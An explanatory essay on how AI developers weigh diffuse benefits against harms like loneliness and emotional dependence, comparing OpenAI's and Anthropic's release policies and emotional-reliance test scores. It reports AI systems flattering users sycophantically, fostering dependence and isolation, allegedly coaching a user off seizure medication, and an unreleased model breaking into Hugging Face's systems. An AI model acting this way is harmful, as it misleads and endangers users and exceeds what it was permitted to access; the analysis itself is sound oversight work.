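# How AI developers weigh diffuse benefits against diffuse harms when they release a model

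## What is a release decision, and when are benefits and harms diffuse?

Companies that build AI chatbots choose how warm to make them. Suppose a developer has a new version that uses a friendlier tone, brings up what the user mentioned last week and readily offers comfort. Many lonely people who try it feel less alone. Some grow dependent on it, talking to it for hours a day, seeing less of their friends and becoming distressed when they lose access. The two groups overlap. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on loneliness and language models (the systems that generate a chatbot's replies), describes research by Liu and colleagues on companion-chatbot users. One type of user, the "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness and also scored higher on problematic use. The developer must decide whether to launch, change or shelve the new version without knowing how much comfort and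 dependence it will cause.

A release decision is a developer's choice to launch, change, restrict or withdraw a model or feature. These decisions are far more common than the launches that make the news. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT.

### Who decides, and what they can choose

OpenAI described its review process in unusual detail after one of those updates, in April 2025, made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a candidate model at the time first went through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Specialists in model behaviour then spent time talking to it, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Safety staff ran their own tests, and a bad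 result on some of these could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

These groups can disagree. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes a product team that tracked how many people came back each day or week, and a separate team responsible for the chatbot's tone. In April 2025, users in an A/B test liked a candidate update and returned to it more often, but the tone team thought it felt off. OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the update, then reversed it within days.

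Developers handle dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, more formally under a safety framework, a standing policy on which risks they test for and what they must do before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 12 developers whose frameworks contain provisions on accountability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, with or without the group's participation, and the board may reverse the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the company's risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release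 adds to what existing products and tools already pose. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for outside review of such reports (Anthropic, 2026).

Outside advisers have less power. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a panel of specialists in psychology, child development and related fields. Individual members had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it remained responsible for its decisions.

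The public sees some of this work in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it published system cards for big launches. A change to an existing model's personality could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people without a system card.

A developer can launch a model, withhold it, or limit access to it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It had planned to launch the model in October (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to stage access, including gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosting the model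 on the developer's own servers so the developer can still change or recall it. A developer can also set age limits, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that this version is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan, a critic of the company, asks why adults do not get the same protection.

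A developer can also change the default and let users override it. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and it has since added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The developer of the warm chatbot in the opening example could ship the new tone switched off, or switched on only for adults.

A developer can still withdraw a product after launch, but by then people have got used to it. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o in early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*). *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research in which some users of AI companions reacted to a personality update with grief. A developer that launches a warm chatbot and later makes it colder therefore does not return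 everyone to where they started.

### What makes an effect diffuse

A diffuse effect is a benefit or harm that reaches many people. It is small for most of them, varies from person to person, appears slowly, and is hard to attribute to any one cause.

Ordinary studies miss small effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Their average loneliness fell only slightly, and detecting even that took 625 participants. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users. By a rough calculation, a trial of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect a difference as small as about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another). Detecting an effect a tenth as large would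 take about a hundred times as many participants. Yet such an effect could matter a great deal in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The average effect is a poor guide when effects vary between users. In 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That comes to 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. At the same rate, a study of 981 users would include one or two such people, too few to noticeably change an average. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research on adolescents that linked social media use to better mood in some, worse mood in others and little change in the rest. They also warn that researchers who look for such differences by searching through subgroups without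 a careful design will turn up false findings.

When a harm is delayed, each reply that contributes to it can look fine on its own. Li and colleagues imagine a user who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is kind and plausible, so a reviewer who read only that answer would pass it, but over weeks the answers may strengthen the user's suspicion. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a classification of emotional harms from chatbots, adds that the timescale of a harm affects whether the person suffering it can notice it.

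Loneliness is hard to attribute to chatbots because lonely people seek them out. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have isolated them, they may have come to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true. Random assignment can separate these explanations, but researchers can seldom assign people to years of heavy use.

All of this holds for benefits too. The comfort a warm chatbot gives is modest for most users and varies from person to person, and some would have cheered up anyway. Immediate comfort is easier to document, though, because users can report it on the spot.

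A weapon attack, by contrast, has a date, identifiable victims and a chain of events that investigators can reconstruct. Developers' safety frameworks mostly address concentrated harm like this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, illustrates severe harm with a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that left ten million people slightly more isolated would not produce such an incident. Li and colleagues argue that the lower visibility of gradual harms is no reason to take them less seriously. They also say that repeated use of AI is not in itself evidence of harm.

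Chatbots used for tutoring or health questions, like those used for companionship, can have diffuse benefits and harms. A tutoring chatbot can help many students understand their work, but other students let it do the work for them and lose skills they would otherwise have practised. A chatbot that answers health questions gives many people quick, useful guidance, but may lead some to put off seeing a doctor.

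Diffuse effects can include individual tragedies. *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (Cara, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by the parents of a 31-year-old woman who died in February 2026, probably of uncontrolled seizures. They allege that ChatGPT coached her to come off her medication quickly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. A court can examine that allegation, but nobody can easily count the people who delayed an appointment by a month because of a chatbot, or those who went sooner because one urged them to.

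### Size, value and authority

People who argue about releases like these often treat three problems as one: nobody knows how large the effects are, people disagree about how to value them, and it is unclear who should decide.

Uncertainty about the size of an effect is factual, and it can change whether a release does more good than harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that the warm chatbot has 100 million users. It raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.01 points on a ten-point scale for nearly everyone and lowers it by 2 points for the 0.15% who become dependent. The gains add up to about 1 million points and the losses to 300,000. If the average gain is really 0.002 points, the total gain falls to about 200,000 and the launch does more harm than good. Both average gains are far too small for a trial of a thousand people to detect. Better studies would reduce the uncertainty, though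 perhaps not before the developer has to decide.

If everyone accepted the higher figure, some people would launch because the gains exceed the losses. Others would refuse to let 150,000 people become much worse off so that millions could feel slightly better. More measurement won't settle that disagreement, or whether dependence that an adult has freely chosen counts as a harm. OpenAI's staff faced this question in 2020, when Replika, an app that offers AI friends, was using the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought the arrangement was too risky for vulnerable users, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Different kinds of harm are also hard to add up. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic losses, physical injuries, violations of rights and "diffuse societal harms", such as the erosion of trust, may have no common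 scale.

Even if people agreed on the facts and the values, they could still disagree about who should decide. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers largely set their own thresholds. They can pass part of the decision to users, as OpenAI did with its warmth settings, or to parents. That seems reasonable when people can see a harm coming, but less so for dependence, which may grow too slowly for the user to notice.

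An A/B test in which users prefer the new version does not by itself solve any of the three problems. A developer relying on the test must separately defend the claims that users' liking the new version shows it did them good, that what users like is what matters, and that the users themselves have chosen it. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update because of positive signals from the users who had tried it, and within days called this the wrong decision.

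### The developer's stake

Approval ratings are a surrogate measure, which means they are easy to collect and stand in for the outcome that matters, in this case the user's wellbeing. Surrogates are often unavoidable, and a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. But OpenAI found that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and it had used such ratings both to train and to test the April update. Return rates have a worse defect, because they don't distinguish people the chatbot has helped from people who can no longer do without it.

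OpenAI also has a commercial interest in return rates, because it needs people to use and pay for ChatGPT. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because this shows that the product is useful. In October 2025, after the company had made the chatbot safer and less flattering, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So the company treats a rise in use both as commercial success and as a sign that users benefit, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer interpreting higher use as a benefit to users.

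Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. People can do this in good faith. A product manager may ask for a controlled trial before believing that a model's warmth causes dependence, yet accept a week of good ratings as proof that it helps. Motivated reasoning is easier when effects are diffuse than when they are concentrated, because the evidence is usually weak enough to support either view and no single disaster exposes a mistake. The bias could also favour removing a feature. A company that faces lawsuits over a few terrible cases has a motive to remove a feature that comforts a great many people, because those who lose that comfort are unlikely to sue.

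## What do developers' policies say about weighing benefits against harms?

A written policy can limit a company's freedom to interpret weak evidence in its own favour, but only for the effects the policy covers. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish policies on when a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's leaders must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's leaders must keep the risk within an acceptable level, regardless of the benefits. Neither company applies its policy to loneliness or emotional dependence. Their guidance on these is in other documents, which describe how a chatbot should behave but include no test for whether to release it.

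### Anthropic's balancing rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, took effect on July 8, 2026. One of its stated aims is that the benefits of Anthropic's models should exceed their costs for the world at large. Anthropic makes that case in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers every model the company has released and some that only its staff use. A new model can launch between reports, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

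To write a report, Anthropic's specialists identify the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, describe the test results and safeguards, and then judge how much risk remains. The company must then say whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and why. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

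Anthropic's policy does not specify a method for weighing benefits against harms. It has no unit for benefits, no list of which benefits count and no standard of evidence for them. It is more specific about risk, and requires the company to describe its evidence for each threat and each model.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 has the same imbalance. Its table of contents lists the benefits on pages 87 to 90 and the overall verdict on page 91, where the next section and the appendices also begin. The part on benefits covers what the world gains from Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Its headings are about especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI, followed by examples and a conclusion. None of the headings mentions an estimate of what users gain. The August 2026 report has a benefits part with the same title, according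 to the table of contents in a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The argument that the world is better off with a safety-minded company at the frontier may be a good reason for Anthropic to exist. It helps little in choosing between two versions of a chatbot, because Anthropic would be at the frontier whichever version it released. The argument would also support almost any release that was not disastrous.

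Anthropic describes the reports as quantifying risk, but it gives some of its main conclusions in words. In August it raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff for one of the February conclusions, about whether a model could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

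According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's models still passed the company's "societal cost-benefit test" in August. One of the risk grades had risen, but the verdict had stayed the same. That could be right, since the benefits may far exceed the risks or may have grown too. But readers can't check this, because they don't know how far the risk would have to rise to change the verdict. Anthropic could tell them with a break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unmeasured effect must be to change a decision.

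### OpenAI's threshold rule

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The second version of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it launched the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

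OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and what OpenAI must do at each level. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

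OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states its deployment rule in terms of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If this exceeds an acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds enough further safeguards. Staff consider how likely the harm is and how large it could be, and they leave a safety margin. They also record why they accepted the risk and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. Listing such changes would suit a companion chatbot well, since the evidence about it will change after launch. For example, a developer could write that its decision to launch no longer holds if the share of users who try and fail to cut down their use passes a stated figure.

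OpenAI applied the threshold rule in August 2026, when it found early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company described the cost and delay to its research as great. Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards, regardless of how large its benefits were.

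OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August because models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How the two rules differ

Under a threshold rule, a developer releases a model only if the harm it expects after safeguards is no greater than the most harm it will accept. Under a balancing rule, it releases the model only if the expected benefit is greater than the harm it expects after safeguards.

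The 100 million users of the invented warm chatbot from the previous section gained a total of either 1 million or 200,000 points of life satisfaction, depending on which estimate of the average gain was right, and those who became dependent lost 300,000 points. Under a balancing rule, the developer would launch the chatbot if it believed the higher estimate but not if it believed the lower one. Under a threshold rule with a limit of 200,000 points of harm, it would not launch under either estimate. With a limit of 500,000, it would launch under either, even though the chatbot does more harm than good at the lower estimate.

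Under a threshold rule, the developer doesn't have to estimate the benefit, which is the quantity it has most reason to exaggerate. The rule can also prevent many small gains from outweighing harm to a minority. And outsiders can tell much more easily when a company has fallen short of a fixed commitment than when it has failed to weigh benefits properly. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections against help with biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous answers. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there.

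A threshold rule still requires someone to weigh benefits against harms when setting the limit, because a sensible limit depends on how useful the product is. Aviation regulators tolerate a very small rate of catastrophic accidents because people want to fly. Phrases such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimize" also leave AI developers room to weigh benefits against harms again later. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so it considers the drawbacks of a safeguard.

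A limit on total harm also works badly for products that reach very different numbers of people. If 0.15% of users become dependent, a chatbot with 1 million users has 1,500 dependent users and one with 100 million has 150,000. The larger product would exceed a limit of 10,000 although it is no worse for each user and its benefits are presumably about a hundred times larger too. A limit on the rate of harm makes more sense for diffuse effects, perhaps with a separate trigger for investigation when the total is very large.

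Anthropic's policy has elements of both rules. Early versions relied on thresholds. GovAI explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The current policy still lists four dangerous levels of capability, but it now separates what Anthropic will do about them from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

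### Why dependence falls outside the rules

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The August Risk Report does not include even large cyberattacks among the main threats it analyses, so a harm like loneliness would not qualify either. Mowshowitz finds the omission of cyberattacks odd, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. He also notes that misaligned models do a lot of smaller harm that does not count in the report's assessment.

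OpenAI's thresholds for severity are lower but still high. The Frontier Governance Framework's example, described earlier, is a single deadly or very costly incident. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition does not specify that the harm must come from a single incident, so a diffuse harm could in principle meet it. For illustration, if a chatbot with 800 million users raised each user's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200,000, about 4,000 more people would die each year, and no ordinary trial could detect the increase.

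However, OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk meets all five of its criteria, and severity is just one of them. The criteria fit a biological weapon much better than they fit dependence.

| OpenAI's criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Dependence on a warm chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm | An attacker follows the model's instructions | Possible, through rare deaths or injuries among a very large number of users |
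| Measurable: tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential for harm | Testers check whether it can guide a novice through laboratory work | The harm depends heavily on the user and on months of use |
| Severe: the harm could reach the stated scale | One attack could do it | Only if many separate cases add up |
| Net new: existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same outcome | The model replaces expertise that the attacker lacks | Companion apps already existed, but with far fewer users |
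| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it | An outbreak may be impossible to contain | The harm builds slowly, and some people recover |

OpenAI has reason to insist that harms be measurable, because a threshold needs a test, and a bad test can hold up a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. But when a company uses measurability to decide which harms its strictest rules will cover, it favours the harms that are easiest to test for, which may not be the worst.

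The last criterion is based on the idea that a developer can correct a slow harm after launch. This approach worked for the April 2025 update because users quickly noticed the model's flattery. It would work less well for dependence, which takes longer to notice and, as the protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest, is painful to undo.

The testing rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply to a new or updated model if there is a plausible chance that it will reach a new capability threshold. A friendlier manner does not make a model better at designing weapons or attacking computers, so the rules would not normally cover a change of tone like the April 2025 update.

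An earlier version of the framework included persuasion, which is closer to dependence than weapons are. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional wellbeing, outside the framework. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for society to act does not excuse the company from acting too.

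The newer framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law includes a related category, harmful manipulation, which covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior". OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, though the definition could be stretched to include a chatbot that a company had tuned to make users feel guilty about leaving. OpenAI has set risk levels for weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

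One argument for keeping these policies narrow is that a committee that had to review every change of tone might give less attention to biological weapons. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address others. But a usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do with a model, and Anthropic does not say in its scaling policy what research finding about dependence would stop or delay a release. OpenAI's framework does not specify this either.

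### Marginal risk

A developer can also argue that its product's marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the harm people already face. If lonely people can download a dozen companion apps today, one more warm chatbot may change very little. This argument is sometimes right, because withholding a product achieves nothing if all its users get the same thing elsewhere.

Both companies allow the argument, with conditions. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition stops two companies that both follow the rule from undercutting each other, but a careless third company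 could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

Under its policy, Anthropic must explain more when it relies on marginal risk, the risk its own model adds, to justify going ahead while the risk from the whole industry is high. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and say how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In all its Risk Reports, it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. This promise matters because the total risk can keep growing even if each step adds only a little.

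Suppose each of ten releases raises the share of users who are dependent by 0.02 percentage points compared with the products already on the market. In a market of 800 million people, each release adds 160,000 dependent users, and the ten together add 1.6 million. A reviewer who compares each release only with its latest rivals will see ten small changes, but a fixed baseline would show the combined increase. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline in its biology threshold, which compares the model's help with what a person could do with the tools available in 2021.

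The argument can also fail when nothing changes over time. Suppose five companies have equally warm chatbots. Each correctly says that if it made its own less warm, its users would move to the other four, so it is responsible for almost none of the harm. All five leave their products unchanged, and all of the harm continues. Only a joint decision or a regulator could reduce it. A joint decision might raise antitrust concerns, but the companies could at least publish comparable figures on dependence, so that none of them could quietly use the others as an excuse.

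Substitution is also less complete than the argument assumes. People who seek out a companion app can probably find another, but a general-purpose chatbot also reaches people who came for help with a spreadsheet and would never have downloaded a companion app. If the developer makes the chatbot warm by default, these people get that warmth without looking for it, so the right comparison for them is having no artificial companion.

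A developer that counts only the harm a release adds must also count only the benefit it adds. If users could find equally good companionship in a rival app, most of the comfort they get from a new chatbot is not an added benefit. A developer could easily weigh the full comfort of millions of users against only the harm that its competitors would not have caused anyway. If developers used the same baseline for both, many launches would turn out to do less good and less harm than they believe.

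### What the models themselves should do

The companies' most direct guidance on dependence is in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's document is a constitution that the company says shapes and defines its models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. If the person has said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

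In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec about respecting users' ties to the real world. The section discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The two approaches could lead to different answers. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot for two hours every evening, see his friends less than he used to and say he is happy with that. Anthropic's test gives a lot of weight to his own considered view. Under OpenAI's guidance, the chatbot should be careful not to draw him further from his friends, whatever his view. In practice, both models might gently ask about his friends. But if he replies that he prefers the chatbot, Anthropic's test gives its model more reason to accept that.

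### Would the user endorse it on reflection?

Anthropic's test has several strengths. It rightly allows some dependence, since people depend on glasses, calculators and each other. It also shows users more respect than letting the company decide what a good social life looks like. And it is stricter than approval ratings, because a person can enjoy a conversation, come back the next day and still wish they spent less time chatting.

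It is hard to decide which of the user's judgments should count. Before he started, the widower might have said that two hours a day with a chatbot would be a sad way to live. After six months, he says it gets him through the evening. After a month without it, he might feel relieved or miserable. His present approval may partly result from the dependence, because he has let some friendships lapse and has less to compare the chatbot with. The "satisfied dependents" described earlier may include people like him. But people also learn from experience what they value, so an outsider who dismissed every judgment made after months of use would also dismiss the best-informed ones.

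Reflection also requires information that the user does not have. To judge whether the chatbot has been good for him, the widower would need to know how his life would have gone without it. He might have joined a choir or watched television alone. Researchers need large randomised trials to answer that question even for an average user, and he has only his own case. He could endorse the chatbot sincerely and after careful thought, but still be wrong about how he would have fared without it.

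The chatbot has even less information. It must use what he types, and possibly notes from earlier conversations, to infer what he would think after careful reflection. A model trained partly on users' approval may tend to infer what users like to hear.

Even if a developer knew which users would endorse their reliance, it would still have to decide how many exceptions are acceptable. If 3% of a product's 100 million users would not endorse theirs, the developer has to decide whether 3 million people are too many. The constitution gives no threshold or balancing rule for that decision. A user's reliance can also harm other people, and the user's approval does not compensate them. For example, the widower's daughter may miss his calls.

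So the test works better as advice about a single conversation than as a rule for launching a product. A developer could still measure part of it. It could ask users how much time they want to spend with the chatbot and compare that with the time they actually spend. It could pay a random sample to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, and then ask how much they want to go back. It would also have to ask people who had left for good, since a survey of current users misses those who decided the chatbot was bad for them.

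These answers would still be self-reports, and people may miss a chatbot within two weeks but need longer to rebuild a friendship. But the answers would separate people who use the chatbot as much as they want to from people who have tried to cut down and failed. Before launch, a developer could set a limit on the size of the second group, beyond which it would have to change the product.

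## What do system cards measure about emotional dependence?

OpenAI's system cards report how often a model's replies break the company's rules on emotional reliance, its term for unhealthy emotional dependence on, or attachment to, a chatbot. They don't report how many users have tried and failed to cut down on using chatbots. OpenAI published the first scores in October 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). By November the test was one of the company's standard checks before a release, according to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

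### How the test works

OpenAI's staff assemble conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, focusing on situations that existing models handled badly. Most of the conversations are very long, and the earlier turns contain bad replies from older models. The new model writes the next reply, and a second language model grades it against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that don't break the policy.

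For example, the widower from the previous section might tell the chatbot that nobody else understands him, after an older model has promised always to be there for him. The new model should fail if it agrees that he needs no one else, and pass if it comforts him and asks about his friends. It could probably also pass by curtly suggesting that he ring someone, because the grader checks only for forbidden content, not warmth.

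The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default in August 2025 passed the test 50.7% of the time, and the version that replaced it in October passed 97.6%. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update. The failure rate on this test fell by about 95%, but OpenAI also said the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The two figures evidently measure different things, and the test probably gives the more flattering one. It consists largely of cases that OpenAI's models were getting wrong, so the old model was bound to look worse than it usually was. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, so the 50.7% score doesn't mean that ChatGPT encouraged dependence in half of its replies to lonely people.

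By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing models with simulated users. A program plays the user, responds to the model's replies and tries to get it to break the rules. OpenAI grades every reply, and the score is the share that comply with its policy. The test can reveal problems that emerge only as a conversation develops, such as a model that begins sensibly but becomes more possessive as the user flatters it.

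OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 96.1% on this test. The model it replaced scored 98.9%, so the failure rate rose from 1.1% to 3.9% of replies. If each reply had the same independent chance of failing, the share of 20-reply conversations with at least one failure would rise from about 20% to 55%. Real failures probably cluster, which would make both shares lower. OpenAI described the two models as largely comparable because the drop in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant. But it published no margins of error with the scores, so readers can't tell how large a decline the test could have missed.

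In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and under the stricter standards OpenAI applies to users under 18.

| Card | Test | Earlier model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5, August version: 50.7% | GPT-5, October version: 97.6% |
| November 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5, October version | GPT-5.1 Instant: slightly worse |
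| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 98.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.1% |
| August 2026 | Standards for under-18s | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 93.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92.1% |
| September 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: better |

These results don't form a trend. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test conversations change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Each card mainly compares a new model with recent ones, so the shifting baseline is a problem here too. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may not be better than the model that ChatGPT used in June, because Sol had scored lower than that model.

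OpenAI's system cards also don't highlight emotional reliance. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) begins with a safety overview, and Mowshowitz (2026) goes through its seven highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They include cyberattacks, AI research, resistance to misuse and the difficulty of monitoring the model's reasoning, but none is about emotional reliance.

### When the measurements disagree

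OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as more conversational than its earlier chat model, so the release moved ChatGPT a little closer to the warm chatbot in the opening example. The model did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test than the October version of GPT-5. OpenAI also measured how often it gave undesirable replies to real users during A/B testing. It seemed to do worse there too, but statistical confidence was low.

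GPT-5.1 Thinking, the other model in the release, varies how long it reasons before answering. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared conversations but better with real users, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating their performance on emotional reliance.

Similarly, in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell in the test with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI released the update and promised to look into the disparity.

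There is good reason to give more weight to data from real users, which show how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, while prepared conversations are close to a worst case. But undesirable replies are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the measurements from real users have wide margins of error. A worst-case test can also detect a fault that would take weeks to show up in ordinary use.

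A developer with two imperfect measurements can usually find one that supports a launch. It could avoid this by deciding beforehand which measurement it will follow. OpenAI gives no minimum score for emotional reliance in either card, so a score of 96.1% has no set consequence. For biology, it prints thresholds next to the results. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 50.6% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, above the 31% threshold for "High" capability, and the company applied the safeguards for that level.

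### What a pass rate leaves out

OpenAI can use simulated users to test whether a model says it is better company than people, but not whether it leads anyone to stop seeing people, because simulated users have no lives outside the test. A chatbot could pass every test and still isolate its users if they enjoyed talking to it for two hours every evening more than going out. A reply that the grader failed might also have no effect on a real person.

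The pass rate is therefore a proxy for dependence. It may be a good one, since a chatbot that discourages people from leaving is presumably worse for them than one that doesn't. To check, a developer would have to compare several models' scores with what happened to their users over the following months.

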